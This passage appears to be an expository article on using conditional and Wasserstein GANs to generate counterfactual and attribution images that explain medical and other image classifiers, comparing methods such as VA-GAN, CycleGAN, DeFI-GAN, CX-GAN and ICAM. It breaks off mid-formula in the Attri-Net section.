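# Conditional and Wasserstein GANs that generate counterfactual and attribution images for classifiers

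## Explaining a classifier by changing its input image

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that it belongs to another class or gets a different answer from an image classifier. It is meant to look real and stay close to the original. Researchers produce these images to explain the decisions of classifiers, most of which are deep neural networks with far too many weights for anyone to find the reason for a decision by inspecting them. One way to produce the images is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one makes images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Much of this work concerns medical scans, where a doctor may want to know why a program found a disease before acting on the result.

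*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A classifier labels a chest X-ray as showing pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. A GAN then generates a second X-ray that looks like the same chest, but the classifier labels this one as having no pleural effusion. The fluid in the first image has a curved upper edge, called the meniscus, which is missing from the second. Subtracting the original from the altered image gives a difference map, which is close to zero wherever the two agree. Most of the change is around the lower lobe of the lung, a region that also matters to radiologists looking for fluid. The map is meant to show which parts of the X-ray the label depended on, and the pair of images is meant to show which features of those parts mattered.

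The classifier to be explained is a trained network $f$, and $f(x)$ is the probability it gives to a class, such as effusion, for an input image $x$. An attribution image is any map over the pixels that marks the signs of a class or the pixels that influence $f$. Difference maps are one kind, and saliency maps are an older and more common kind.

### Saliency maps show where

A saliency map comes from the classifier's own gradients or internal activations, with no generative model involved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the gradient version. They begin with a classifier so simple that its score for a class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$. In that model the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$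 a linear function approximates it, with weights

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The saliency map shows their absolute values (for a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels), so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Class activation mapping, a related technique, adds up the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its contribution to the class. The resulting map has that layer's resolution, which is usually much lower than the image's.

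Maps of this kind can locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with a network trained only on image labels. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than labels. But the maps show little besides location. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change, so the map is the same whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score. In medicine, location is often not enough to tell diagnoses apart. Singla and colleagues point out that different diagnoses may affect the same anatomical region and so produce similar heatmaps. A bright patch at the base of the lung, for example, could fit either fluid or an infection.

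Deleting parts of the image has the same limit. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) tried it on brain scans in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, looking for the region whose removal most lowered the classifier's prediction of disease. Removing the diagnostic region leaves a scan with no clear diagnosis, not one that resembles a scan from the other class. The mask marking the removed region shows where the disease is visible but not what it does to the tissue.

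### Three demands, and a solution that explains nothing

A counterfactual image should show what change to the input would change the classifier's answer. It must look like a real image of its kind, the classifier must give it the new answer, and little else may change, since otherwise the new answer can't be attributed to the visible difference. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) calls these criteria realism, validity and closeness. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) divides closeness into proximity (the images are similar) and sparsity (few attributes differ), and adds the criterion that several counterfactuals for one image should differ from one another.

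*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does not score counterfactuals by their distance from the original image, on the ground that an edit made of many small changes all over the image scores well but tells the user nothing, whereas a readable counterfactual changes one factor clearly. The objection has some force, because adversarial attacks almost perfectly meet the demands of staying close to the original and changing the classifier's answer, yet their output is useless as an explanation.

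The procedure follows the gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels until the classifier's answer changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an article on automated decisions and European data protection law, noted that computer scientists already had efficient algorithms for this, known as adversarial perturbations, which they used to fool classifiers. Applied to an image, these algorithms typically add noise that people cannot see.

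Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why with a short calculation. Take a linear score $w^{T}x$ and allow each of the $n$ pixel values to change by at most $\epsilon$. The best choice is to move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score then grows by

$$w^{T}\eta = \epsilon\, m\, n, \qquad \eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

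The visible size of the change stays at $\epsilon$ as $n$ grows, but its effect on the score increases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, a linear model's score moves as far as if about a thousand inputs of average weight had each changed by a full unit. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. A perturbation of that size changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

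In their example with handwritten digits, a plain logistic regression distinguished 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. A larger perturbation ($\epsilon = 0.25$) raised the error to 99%. The gradient method is exact for a linear model, so this perturbation is a completely faithful picture of what the classifier responds to. Yet a human observer could not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7, which shows that an explanation can be faithful to the classifier without being readable.

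*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) describes the same problem with photographs, where the smallest edit that flips the label "bird" makes changes scattered over the image rather than concentrated on the bird. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) attributes part of the problem to spurious local variations in $f$, small bumps in its output that a search can exploit but that reveal little about how $f$ behaves over larger distances. The problem persists in newer networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still studies pairs of images that look identical to a person but get different labels.

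One algorithm can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes them by their relation to the true label and by how far they may be from the original input. The X-ray illustrates the first difference. If the alteration removes the fluid from the image, "no effusion" is the correct answer, but if it only adds invisible noise, the fluid is still there and the classifier is wrong.

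A search can penalize large or jagged changes, and Baumgartner and colleagues tried such a search as a comparison for their own method. But small, smooth changes can still look unrealistic, so realism has to come from some model of what real images look like. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and passes the adversarial attack through it. GANs came earlier and are still used alongside diffusion models. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses one method of each type as a state-of-the-art baseline.

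### The GAN game and its conditional form

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The game is

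$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ rates real images as real, and the second when it rates generated ones as fake. Training alternates between a few steps that improve $D$ and one step that improves $G$. Early in training, the generated images are crude and $D$ classifies them as fake with near certainty, so the second term gives $G$ almost no gradient. $G$ is therefore usually trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives stronger gradients at that stage.

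For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator has a simple form. If $p(x)$ is the density of real images at $x$ and $q(x)$ that of generated ones, then $D^*(x) = p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Putting this back into the objective gives

$$-\log 4 + 2\,D_{\text{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of real and generated images. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard measure of mismatch) from $P$ and from $Q$ to their equal mixture. It is zero only when $P = Q$. The ideal game therefore ends with a generator that reproduces the real distribution, and a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

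Real discriminators are finite networks, so a good result in the game is weaker evidence that the generated images are realistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that generated images may pass because they are close to the real ones or because the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference. An altered X-ray that passes may therefore still differ from real X-rays in ways that particular discriminator cannot detect.

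In the plain game nobody can choose what kind of image comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added the choice by feeding a condition $c$, such as a class label, to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x\,|\,c)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z\,|\,c)))].$$

The discriminator now compares a generated image with real images that carry the same condition, so even a realistic 3 fails if the generator was asked for a 7. Mirza and Osindero showed this on handwritten digits and presented their results as a proof of concept; by their likelihood estimate, the conditional network did worse than the unconditional one. To produce counterfactuals, the generator needs the original image as an input. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) replaces the random numbers with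 that image and conditions the generator on the classifier's current prediction and the desired one.

### Translation without pairs

A network could learn the change by direct imitation if it had pairs of X-rays that were identical except that one showed an effusion (a buildup of fluid) and the other did not. Hospitals rarely have such pairs. Their X-rays with and without effusions usually come from different people.

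Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, addressed this situation with CycleGAN, which they demonstrated on collections such as horses and zebras, and summer and winter landscapes. They observed that the adversarial loss alone leaves the task under-determined, because infinitely many mappings turn the first collection into something distributed like the second. A generator could turn patient A's X-ray into a realistic, clear X-ray of patient B, and the discriminator could not detect the mismatch because it doesn't receive the input. The difference map would then mostly show anatomical differences between the two patients, such as the shape of their ribs.

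CycleGAN therefore trains two generators together, $G_{AB}$ from the first class to the second and $G_{BA}$ back again, each with its own discriminator. It adds a penalty whenever the round trip fails to restore the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\|G_{BA}(G_{AB}(a)) - a\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{b}\,\|G_{AB}(G_{BA}(b)) - b\|_1 .$$

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and the cycle-consistency term $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda = 10$ in the experiments. Cycle consistency rules out mappings that discard information, such as one that turns every X-ray into the same image of a clear chest.

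The cycle loss does not by itself force the alteration to be small. If $G_{AB}$ swapped patients according to some fixed scheme and $G_{BA}$ undid the swap exactly, the cycle loss would be zero and the images would pass both discriminators. Network architecture and training make such a scheme unlikely, but the objective allows it. Van Looveren and colleagues use both a cycle term and a direct penalty on the pixel difference between the original and the counterfactual.

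### The Wasserstein GAN

The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the same value for any two distributions that don't overlap, however close they are. This matters for images in particular, because real images and the images a generator can make each occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Two such thin sets can lie close together without overlapping, and a discriminator can then separate them perfectly.

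The simplest example has one number in place of an image. Let the real data always be 0 and let the generator always output $t$, so that $P$ and $Q_t$ are point masses at 0 and at $t$. For any $t \neq 0$, the equal mixture $M$ puts probability ½ on each point. The divergence from $P$ to $M$ is $\log(1/\tfrac12) = \log 2$, the divergence from $Q_t$ to $M$ is the same, and so

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q_t) = \log 2 \quad \text{for every } t \neq 0 .$$

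The value is the same whether the generator misses by 0.001 or by 1,000, so its slope with respect to $t$ is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed a different distance, the least total work needed to move the probability mass of one distribution so that it forms the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\| ,$$

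where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the mass of $P$ with that of $Q$. In the example there is only one way. All the mass travels from 0 to $t$, and $W_1 = |t|$. This shrinks steadily as the generator improves, and its slope always points towards 0. Arjovsky and colleagues worked out the same contrast for two parallel lines in a plane, a small model of two thin sets that do not meet, and proved that under mild conditions the distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters.

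Nobody can search over all pairings of images. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, replaces that search with one over functions:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|h\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[h(y)] .$$

The condition $\|h\|_L \le 1$ means that $h$ is "1-Lipschitz", so its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them, and its slope is at most 1 in absolute value. A neural network serves as $h$. It is called the critic because it outputs an unbounded score, whereas a discriminator outputs a probability. For $t > 0$, the function $h(x) = -x$ is an optimal critic because $h(0) - h(t) = t$, and no 1-Lipschitz function can give a larger difference between two points at distance $t$. Without the limit on the slope, $h(x) = -Kx$ would give $Kt$ for any $K$, so the difference in scores would no longer measure the distance between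 the points.

Keeping the slope down in a real network is awkward. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, and themselves called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found on toy data that clipped critics learn functions that are far too simple. In a 12-layer network, the gradients grew or decayed exponentially from layer to layer. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

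$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} h(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x} .$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\tilde{x}$ is a generated one and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the penalty applies at random points on the straight lines between real and generated images. They set $\lambda = 10$ and updated the critic five times for each generator update. The penalty pushes the critic's slope toward exactly 1 because the ideal critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data.

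The theorem requires a limit on the slope everywhere, but the penalty applies only at sampled points, so the value computed from a trained critic approximates $W_1$ with unknown accuracy. Sources also disagree about whether the new distance prevents mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, but *From Approximation to Emergence* lists it among the problems that the Wasserstein objective does not remove.

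### Explaining the classes or explaining the classifier

None of the objectives of Goodfellow, Zhu or Arjovsky and their colleagues includes the classifier $f$. A GAN trained with them on X-rays with and without effusions learns how the two sets differ from the images and their labels. One could train it and produce altered images and difference maps without a classifier.

Baumgartner and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN to produce a map that, when added to the scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease, makes it indistinguishable from scans of people with a milder impairment. They did not use a classifier because classifiers may ignore evidence. If two signs of a disease always occur together, a classifier can reach full accuracy using only one, and a correct explanation of that classifier would omit the other. A doctor who wants to know every effect of the disease needs to see both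 signs. Murtaza (2026) gives the same reason for a cycle-consistent method in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, arguing that classifiers use a minimal set of discriminative features.

Someone deciding whether to trust the classifier $f$ needs explanations that depend on $f$. Singla and colleagues object that CycleGAN explanations are independent of the classifier, so they add a loss term that penalises differences between the requested output and $f$'s output for the altered image.

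Suppose many of the X-rays with fluid also show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the fluid out. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. A generator that has learned the difference between the two collections will tend to remove the fluid and the drain together, because an X-ray that still showed a drain would look out of place among the clear ones. It will do so, and produce the same difference map, whether $f$ relies on the fluid, the drain or both. Running $f$ on the altered X-ray shows whether its answer changes, but not which of the two removals was responsible.

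## Theory of the Wasserstein approach: a map that removes the signs of a class

Baumgartner and colleagues' Wasserstein method, VA-GAN (visual attribution GAN), turns images from a class of interest, here Alzheimer's disease, into images from a baseline class. The baseline was mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in mental abilities that raises the risk of Alzheimer's but does not always lead to it. The researchers chose this baseline over healthy people because they wanted to compare the maps with earlier and later scans of the same person, and few people in the database went from healthy to Alzheimer's, while more went from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's. Because a map shows only differences from the baseline, it leaves out changes that the two conditions share.

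### From a patient's scan to a baseline scan

Training repeats four steps.

1. The generator $M$ reads a scan $x$ from the class of interest, where an ordinary GAN's generator would read random numbers. It outputs a map $M(x)$ of the same size.
2. Adding the map to the scan gives the altered scan $y = x + M(x)$.
3. The critic $h$ scores altered scans and real baseline scans. Its updates, several for each update of the generator, widen the gap between the two average scores, while a gradient penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
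4. The generator's update narrows the gap. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values in the map, discourages changes that do little to narrow it.

Write $P_0$ for the distribution of baseline images and $P_1$ for that of the class of interest. The full objective is

$$\min_M \max_{\|h\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_1}[h(x+M(x))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_1}\|M(x)\|_1 .$$

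Baumgartner and colleagues set $\lambda = 100$ and gave the gradient penalty a weight of 10. With the best possible critic, the first two terms equal the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of baseline scans, $P_0$, and the distribution of altered scans, $Q_M$. The generator therefore minimises $W_1(P_0, Q_M) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|M(x)\|_1$. Without the $L_1$ penalty, it could change a brain's anatomy so much that the scan showed a different person.

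The generator is a U-Net, a network that condenses the scan into a coarse summary and then expands it. Skip connections carry fine detail from the first half to the second, so the map has the full resolution of the scan. VA-GAN needs only a rigid alignment of the scans, whereas earlier statistical methods for mapping the effects of a disease first had to warp every brain onto a common template, which added errors.

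During training, $M$ receives no baseline scans as input, so its output for a baseline scan has no defined meaning. Users therefore need to know the class of a new scan before applying the map, and Baumgartner and colleagues assume that an expert or a separate classifier has already determined it.

### Evidence that a classifier can ignore

Baumgartner and colleagues leave out the classifier because it may ignore redundant evidence. In support, they cite research suggesting that neural networks compress their input during training, keeping what predicts the label and losing the rest.

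The problem arises even without any theory of compression. Suppose a dataset of two-pixel images in which every baseline image is $(0,0)$ and class 1 adds 1 to both pixels, so every image of class 1 is $(1,1)$. A classifier $f$ that uses only the first pixel, and predicts class 1 when that pixel exceeds ½, classifies every image correctly.

The Wasserstein map for $(1,1)$ is $(-1,-1)$. The only baseline image is $(0,0)$, and the critic can still tell the two collections apart if either pixel keeps its extra brightness. A counterfactual for $f$ need only bring the first pixel below ½. The comparison method that Baumgartner and colleagues built around a classifier behaves this way. It searches for a map $m$ that minimises

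$$f(x+m) + \omega_1\|m\|_1 + \omega_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|^2 ,$$

where the second term favours small maps and the third favours smooth ones. Changing the second pixel does nothing to $f$ and adds to the L1 term. The smoothness term pulls the second pixel along with the first, but with the weights they used ($\omega_1 = 0.01$ and $\omega_2 = 0.00001$) it is far too weak to matter. The search darkens the first pixel and leaves the second at 1.

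Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The Wasserstein map shows all the signs of class 1, while the search finds the one sign that $f$ uses. But the search ends near $(0,1)$, an image that belongs to neither class. If the counterfactual also had to look like a real baseline image, both pixels would have to change, and the explanation would match the Wasserstein map and no longer show which sign $f$ uses.

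Baumgartner and colleagues saw a similar effect in synthetic images with bright squares planted in noise. Saliency maps suggested that their classifier relied on one edge of a square. A reviewer suspected that the classifier's final layers were the cause, so they trained a second classifier with a different design. Its saliency maps faintly showed a second square but still concentrated on a single edge, and the random initial weights determined which one. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore rely on different evidence. VA-GAN uses neither classifier, so its map would be the same in both cases.

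### How heavy the penalty can be

The two-pixel example also shows how large $\lambda$ may be. Let the map darken both pixels by $t$, between 0 and 1. The altered image $(1-t, 1-t)$ is then at distance $\sqrt2\,(1-t)$ from the baseline, and the L1 norm of the map is $2t$. The generator's objective is

$$\sqrt2\,(1-t) + 2\lambda t = \sqrt2 + (2\lambda - \sqrt2)\,t .$$

This is a straight line in $t$. When $\lambda$ is below $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, the line falls, so the best map removes both changes completely. Above that value the line rises, so the best map is zero. Changing the two pixels by unequal amounts does no better, and adding the same random noise to both classes does not change the threshold.

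If a disease adds a fixed pattern to $k$ pixels, removing all of it is optimal only if $\lambda \le 1/\sqrt{k}$. A change spread over a whole organ therefore needs a smaller $\lambda$ than a small lesion.

For any two classes at all, a weight above 1 makes the zero map the best one. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(P_0,P_1) \le W_1(P_0,Q_M) + W_1(Q_M,P_1) \le W_1(P_0,Q_M) + \mathbb{E}\|M(x)\|_1 .$$

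The last step pairs each scan with its altered version. The Euclidean distance between them is $\|M(x)\|_2$, which is never more than the L1 norm $\|M(x)\|_1$. Rearranging shows that the objective for any map is at least $W_1(P_0,P_1) + (\lambda-1)\,\mathbb{E}\|M(x)\|_1$. The zero map scores exactly $W_1(P_0,P_1)$, so every other map scores worse when $\lambda > 1$.

Baumgartner and colleagues report a weight of 100, and their maps were not zero. Both results make sense if the L1 norm is averaged over the voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) rather than summed. Each brain scan had 128 × 160 × 112 = 2,293,760 voxels, so an averaged norm with weight 100 equals a summed norm with weight 0.00004. This is well below 0.00066, the threshold for a pattern that covers every voxel. For the synthetic images of 112 by 112 pixels, the equivalent weight is 0.0080, narrowly below the threshold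 of 0.0089. Baumgartner and colleagues write a plain L1 norm and do not mention averaging, so this explanation is an inference from the arithmetic that could be checked in the released code.

The gradient penalty only discourages steep slopes, so the critic's slope can exceed 1, but probably not by enough to overcome a summed norm with weight 100. If the true distance between the classes is $W$, a slope of $s$ adds about $sW$ to the critic's objective and the penalty subtracts $10(s-1)^2$, so the best slope is $1 + W/20$. In the two-pixel example that is 1.07, while overcoming the norm would require 141. On brain scans the slope would have to exceed 100, which would take a distance of about 2,000 between the classes. Two scans that differ by the maximum amount in every voxel are only about 3,000 apart.

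Some indirect support comes from *Interpretation of Disease Evidence for Medical Images Using Adversarial Deformation Fields* by Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and colleagues (2020), who ran the original VA-GAN code on the same dementia data with a weight of 100 and also obtained nonzero maps. Like Baumgartner and colleagues, they write VA-GAN's penalty as a plain norm, although the formula for their own penalty explicitly divides by the number of pixels.

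### Which baseline image a patient receives

Even with a suitable weight, the objective does not fully determine the map. It depends only on the distribution of the altered images and the average size of the changes, and these do not determine which patient received which altered image.

Suppose that each image is a single number, the brightness of one region. Half the people in the baseline group have brightness 1 and half have 2. The disease adds 1, so patients have brightness 2 or 3. Two different maps turn the patients into a perfect copy of the baseline group:

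| Map | Patient at 2 becomes | Patient at 3 becomes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the disease | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixes up the patients | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average change is the same, so both maps score equally under VA-GAN's objective for any value of $\lambda$. But the second map shows no disease in one patient and twice the true effect in the other. The wrong map can even require less change than the correct one if the disease brightens the region in some people and darkens it in others. For example, suppose the disease raises the region's intensity from 1 to 2.5 in one person and lowers it from 2 to 1.5 in another. Undoing this takes a total change of 2, but moving 2.5 to 2 and 1.5 to 1 gives the same two healthy values with a total change of only 1.

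Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, object more broadly that VA-GAN turns a patient's scan into any normal-looking image, so the map may show anatomical differences that have nothing to do with the disease. Murtaza repeats the point and describes the result as a random permutation of the images. That description overstates the network's freedom, because the L1 penalty discourages large changes to a patient's anatomy. The U-Net design probably helps too, because it tends to treat similar scans alike. But neither ensures that the output matches the patient's own healthy scan, and several research groups have tried to narrow the range of possible outputs.

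### Deforming the image

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues restricted the kind of change that the generator can make. In their method, DeFI-GAN, the generator outputs a deformation field $\phi$, which assigns an arrow to each pixel $p$. The arrow points to the place in the original image from which that pixel takes its brightness:

$$y(p) = x(p + \phi(p)) .$$

The critic and its gradient penalty are the same as in VA-GAN. In place of the L1 penalty there is a smoothness penalty, which compares each arrow with those of the neighbouring pixels $\mathcal{N}(p)$ and averages over all $N$ pixels:

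$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}(p)} \|\phi(p)-\phi(n)\|_2 .$$

Its weight was 10 for brain scans and 25 for chest X-rays. The method suits diseases that move, shrink or enlarge parts of the body, and its arrows are easy to read. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), for instance, the windpipe may narrow. DeFI-GAN shows this as arrows across the windpipe, while VA-GAN's difference map has a dark blur at the top of the image. However, a deformation cannot produce new colours or textures. It could remove fluid from an X-ray only by stretching nearby lung over it, and it could do nothing with the one-number images in the table.

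A deformation can still change the wrong anatomy, because it can warp one person's brain into the shape of another's. The smoothness penalty applies to uneven arrows but not to long ones, so it doesn't prevent the entire image from shifting. On the COPD X-rays, the fields moved the shoulders in a few images. They also enlarged the top of the lungs, although COPD makes the lungs larger and a healthy version should have smaller ones. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that patients with stiff shoulders may have trouble getting into the standard X-ray position, and add that all the unexpected changes could be biases of the dataset. If so, the generator reproduced real differences between the two collections that were not part of the disease.

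Age raises the same difficulty, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that VA-GAN also captures the effects of ageing. Restricting the form of the map does not help here, because a generator trained only on two collections of images has no information about which of their differences the disease caused.

### Redrawing the image

Wolleb, Sandkühler and Cattin (2020), in *DeScarGAN*, suspected that additive maps make it hard to show deformations, and had the generator draw a complete new image. It has two branches. $G_h$ draws a healthy version of any input and $G_p$ a diseased version, and the attribution image is the difference between the healthy version and the input. For an input $x$ of class $c$, with $\bar c$ as the other class, the generator minimises

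$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 50\,\mathbb{E}\|x - G_c(x)\|_2 + 50\,\mathbb{E}\|x - G_c(G_{\bar c}(x))\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} .$$

The first term is a Wasserstein loss, with a separate critic for each class. The second, the identity loss, requires a branch to leave an image unchanged if it already belongs to that branch's class. The third is cycle consistency, and the last rewards images that a built-in classifier assigns to the intended class.

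An additive map can produce any image that a full redrawing can, because any image $y$ equals $x + (y - x)$. Baumgartner and colleagues saw their additive maps reverse some of the shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain region that Alzheimer's affects early. Unlike VA-GAN, DeScarGAN is trained with identity and cycle terms and without a penalty on the size of the change between classes. Its generator also lacks the uppermost skip connection, which Wolleb and colleagues found too restrictive. They compared the complete systems, so better images from DeScarGAN do not show that the additive form limited VA-GAN.

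The identity loss makes things worse in the one-number example. $G_h$ must leave a healthy image of brightness 2 unchanged, so it also leaves a patient's image of brightness 2 unchanged, because the two are identical. It must then turn brightness 3 into 1 to reproduce the baseline group. This map, which mixes up the patients, is now the only one that satisfies every term. In real images, other features usually separate healthy images from patients' images, but where the classes overlap, the identity loss favours reporting no disease.

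### Translating the image back

Zia and colleagues turned to cycle consistency. Their first version of CX-GAN (counterfactual explanation GAN) works in two stages. A CycleGAN produces a healthy counterpart for each abnormal scan, and a second network learns from these artificial pairs to output the map. Errors in the first stage carry over to the second, so they also built an integrated version. In this one $M$ replaces the CycleGAN generator that goes from abnormal to normal, and an ordinary generator $G$ goes back. With $x^+$ for an abnormal image and $x^-$ for a normal one, the cycle loss is

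$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G(x^+ + M(x^+)) - x^+\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(x^-) + M(G(x^-)) - x^-\|_1 .$$

(The paper prints $x^+$ in place of the first $G(x^-)$ in the second term, but the round trip makes sense only with $G(x^-)$.) The rest of the objective is the original GAN loss with two discriminators, so CX-GAN drops the Wasserstein distance. It also does not penalize the size of the map.

CX-GAN's lack of an L1 penalty matters for the objection it was meant to answer, because VA-GAN's penalty at least discouraged large reassignments of patients. A cycle loss does not penalize any reassignment that the return generator can undo, including the wrong map in the table, which can be reversed by mapping 2 to 2 and 1 to 3. If CX-GAN's maps are more specific to the patient, as Zia and colleagues report, the networks and their training must be part of the reason.

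Cycle consistency also works against the removal of a lesion. To restore the original scan, $G$ has to put the tumour back in the right place using only the supposedly healthy image. That image must therefore keep at least a faint trace of where the tumour was.

Murtaza's 2026 version reverses the direction of the map. An ordinary generator turns the abnormal image into a normal one, and the map generator adds the disease to a normal image:

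$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_X(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log(1 - D_X(y + M(y)))] ,$$

where $y$ is now a real normal image and $D_X$ is the discriminator for abnormal ones. For a patient, the map starts from the generated healthy image and shows what to add to get the patient's scan. If the round trip is exact, this is the difference between the original and its healthy version, or the 2023 kind of map with the sign reversed. For a healthy person the task has many answers, since a tumour could appear in many places, and a generator with no random input picks one of them.

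Zia's *Visual Attribution using Adversarial Latent Transformations* later moved the addition from the pixels to a compressed code of the abnormal image. The network adds a vector to this code and decodes the sum into a normal image.

### A classifier that reads the map

All these maps face another objection if offered as explanations of a classifier. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation's fidelity as how well it reflects the inner workings of the associated model. VA-GAN's map has no associated model, so it cannot have fidelity in this sense.

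*ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) trains the classifier and the map together. It was designed to address two limitations of VA-GAN, which requires the label in advance and produces only one map per scan. ICAM splits each scan into two codes. The content code holds what the classes have in common, such as the general shape and folds of the brain, and the attribute code holds what separates them. A classification layer predicts the class from the attribute code. A generator $G$ combines the two codes into an image, so replacing a patient's attribute code with one from the other class produces a counterfactual. Subtracting the original scan from this counterfactual gives the map.

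The full objective is a weighted sum of these terms:

- an adversarial loss on the content code, which stops a discriminator from telling the class from it;
- a classification loss on the attribute code;
- a Kullback-Leibler term that keeps attribute codes close to a normal distribution, so that one can draw new codes at random;
- a loss for recovering a random attribute code from the image that $G$ makes with it;
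- an adversarial loss and a classification loss on the generated images;
- an L1 penalty on the map;
- reconstruction and cycle losses on the images.

To explain a new scan, ICAM draws random attribute codes until the classification layer assigns one to the other class. Repeating this many times gives an average map and a variance map, which shows how much the explanation changes between codes. VA-GAN produces only one baseline image, so it cannot show this variation. *ICAM-reg* (2021) extends the system to continuous quantities, since most diseases lie on a spectrum.

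ICAM's map can still show changes that do not affect its classifier. Suppose the attribute code stores both pixels of the two-pixel example, but the classification layer uses only the first. An attribute code drawn from the other class would usually change both pixels, so the map would also show the change in the second.

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, tied the two more closely by making the map the classifier's only input. Their system, Attri-Net, handles chest X-rays that may show several findings at once. One generator serves all of them. It receives a code for the finding $c$, as in a conditional GAN, and outputs a VA-GAN-style map $M_c(x)$ that should remove that finding. A logistic regression then computes the probability of the finding from the map:

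$$p(y_c = 1\,|\,x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w^{(c)}_{ij}\, S(M_c(x))_{ij}\Big) .$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability and $S$ averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. The generator minimises, summed over the findings,

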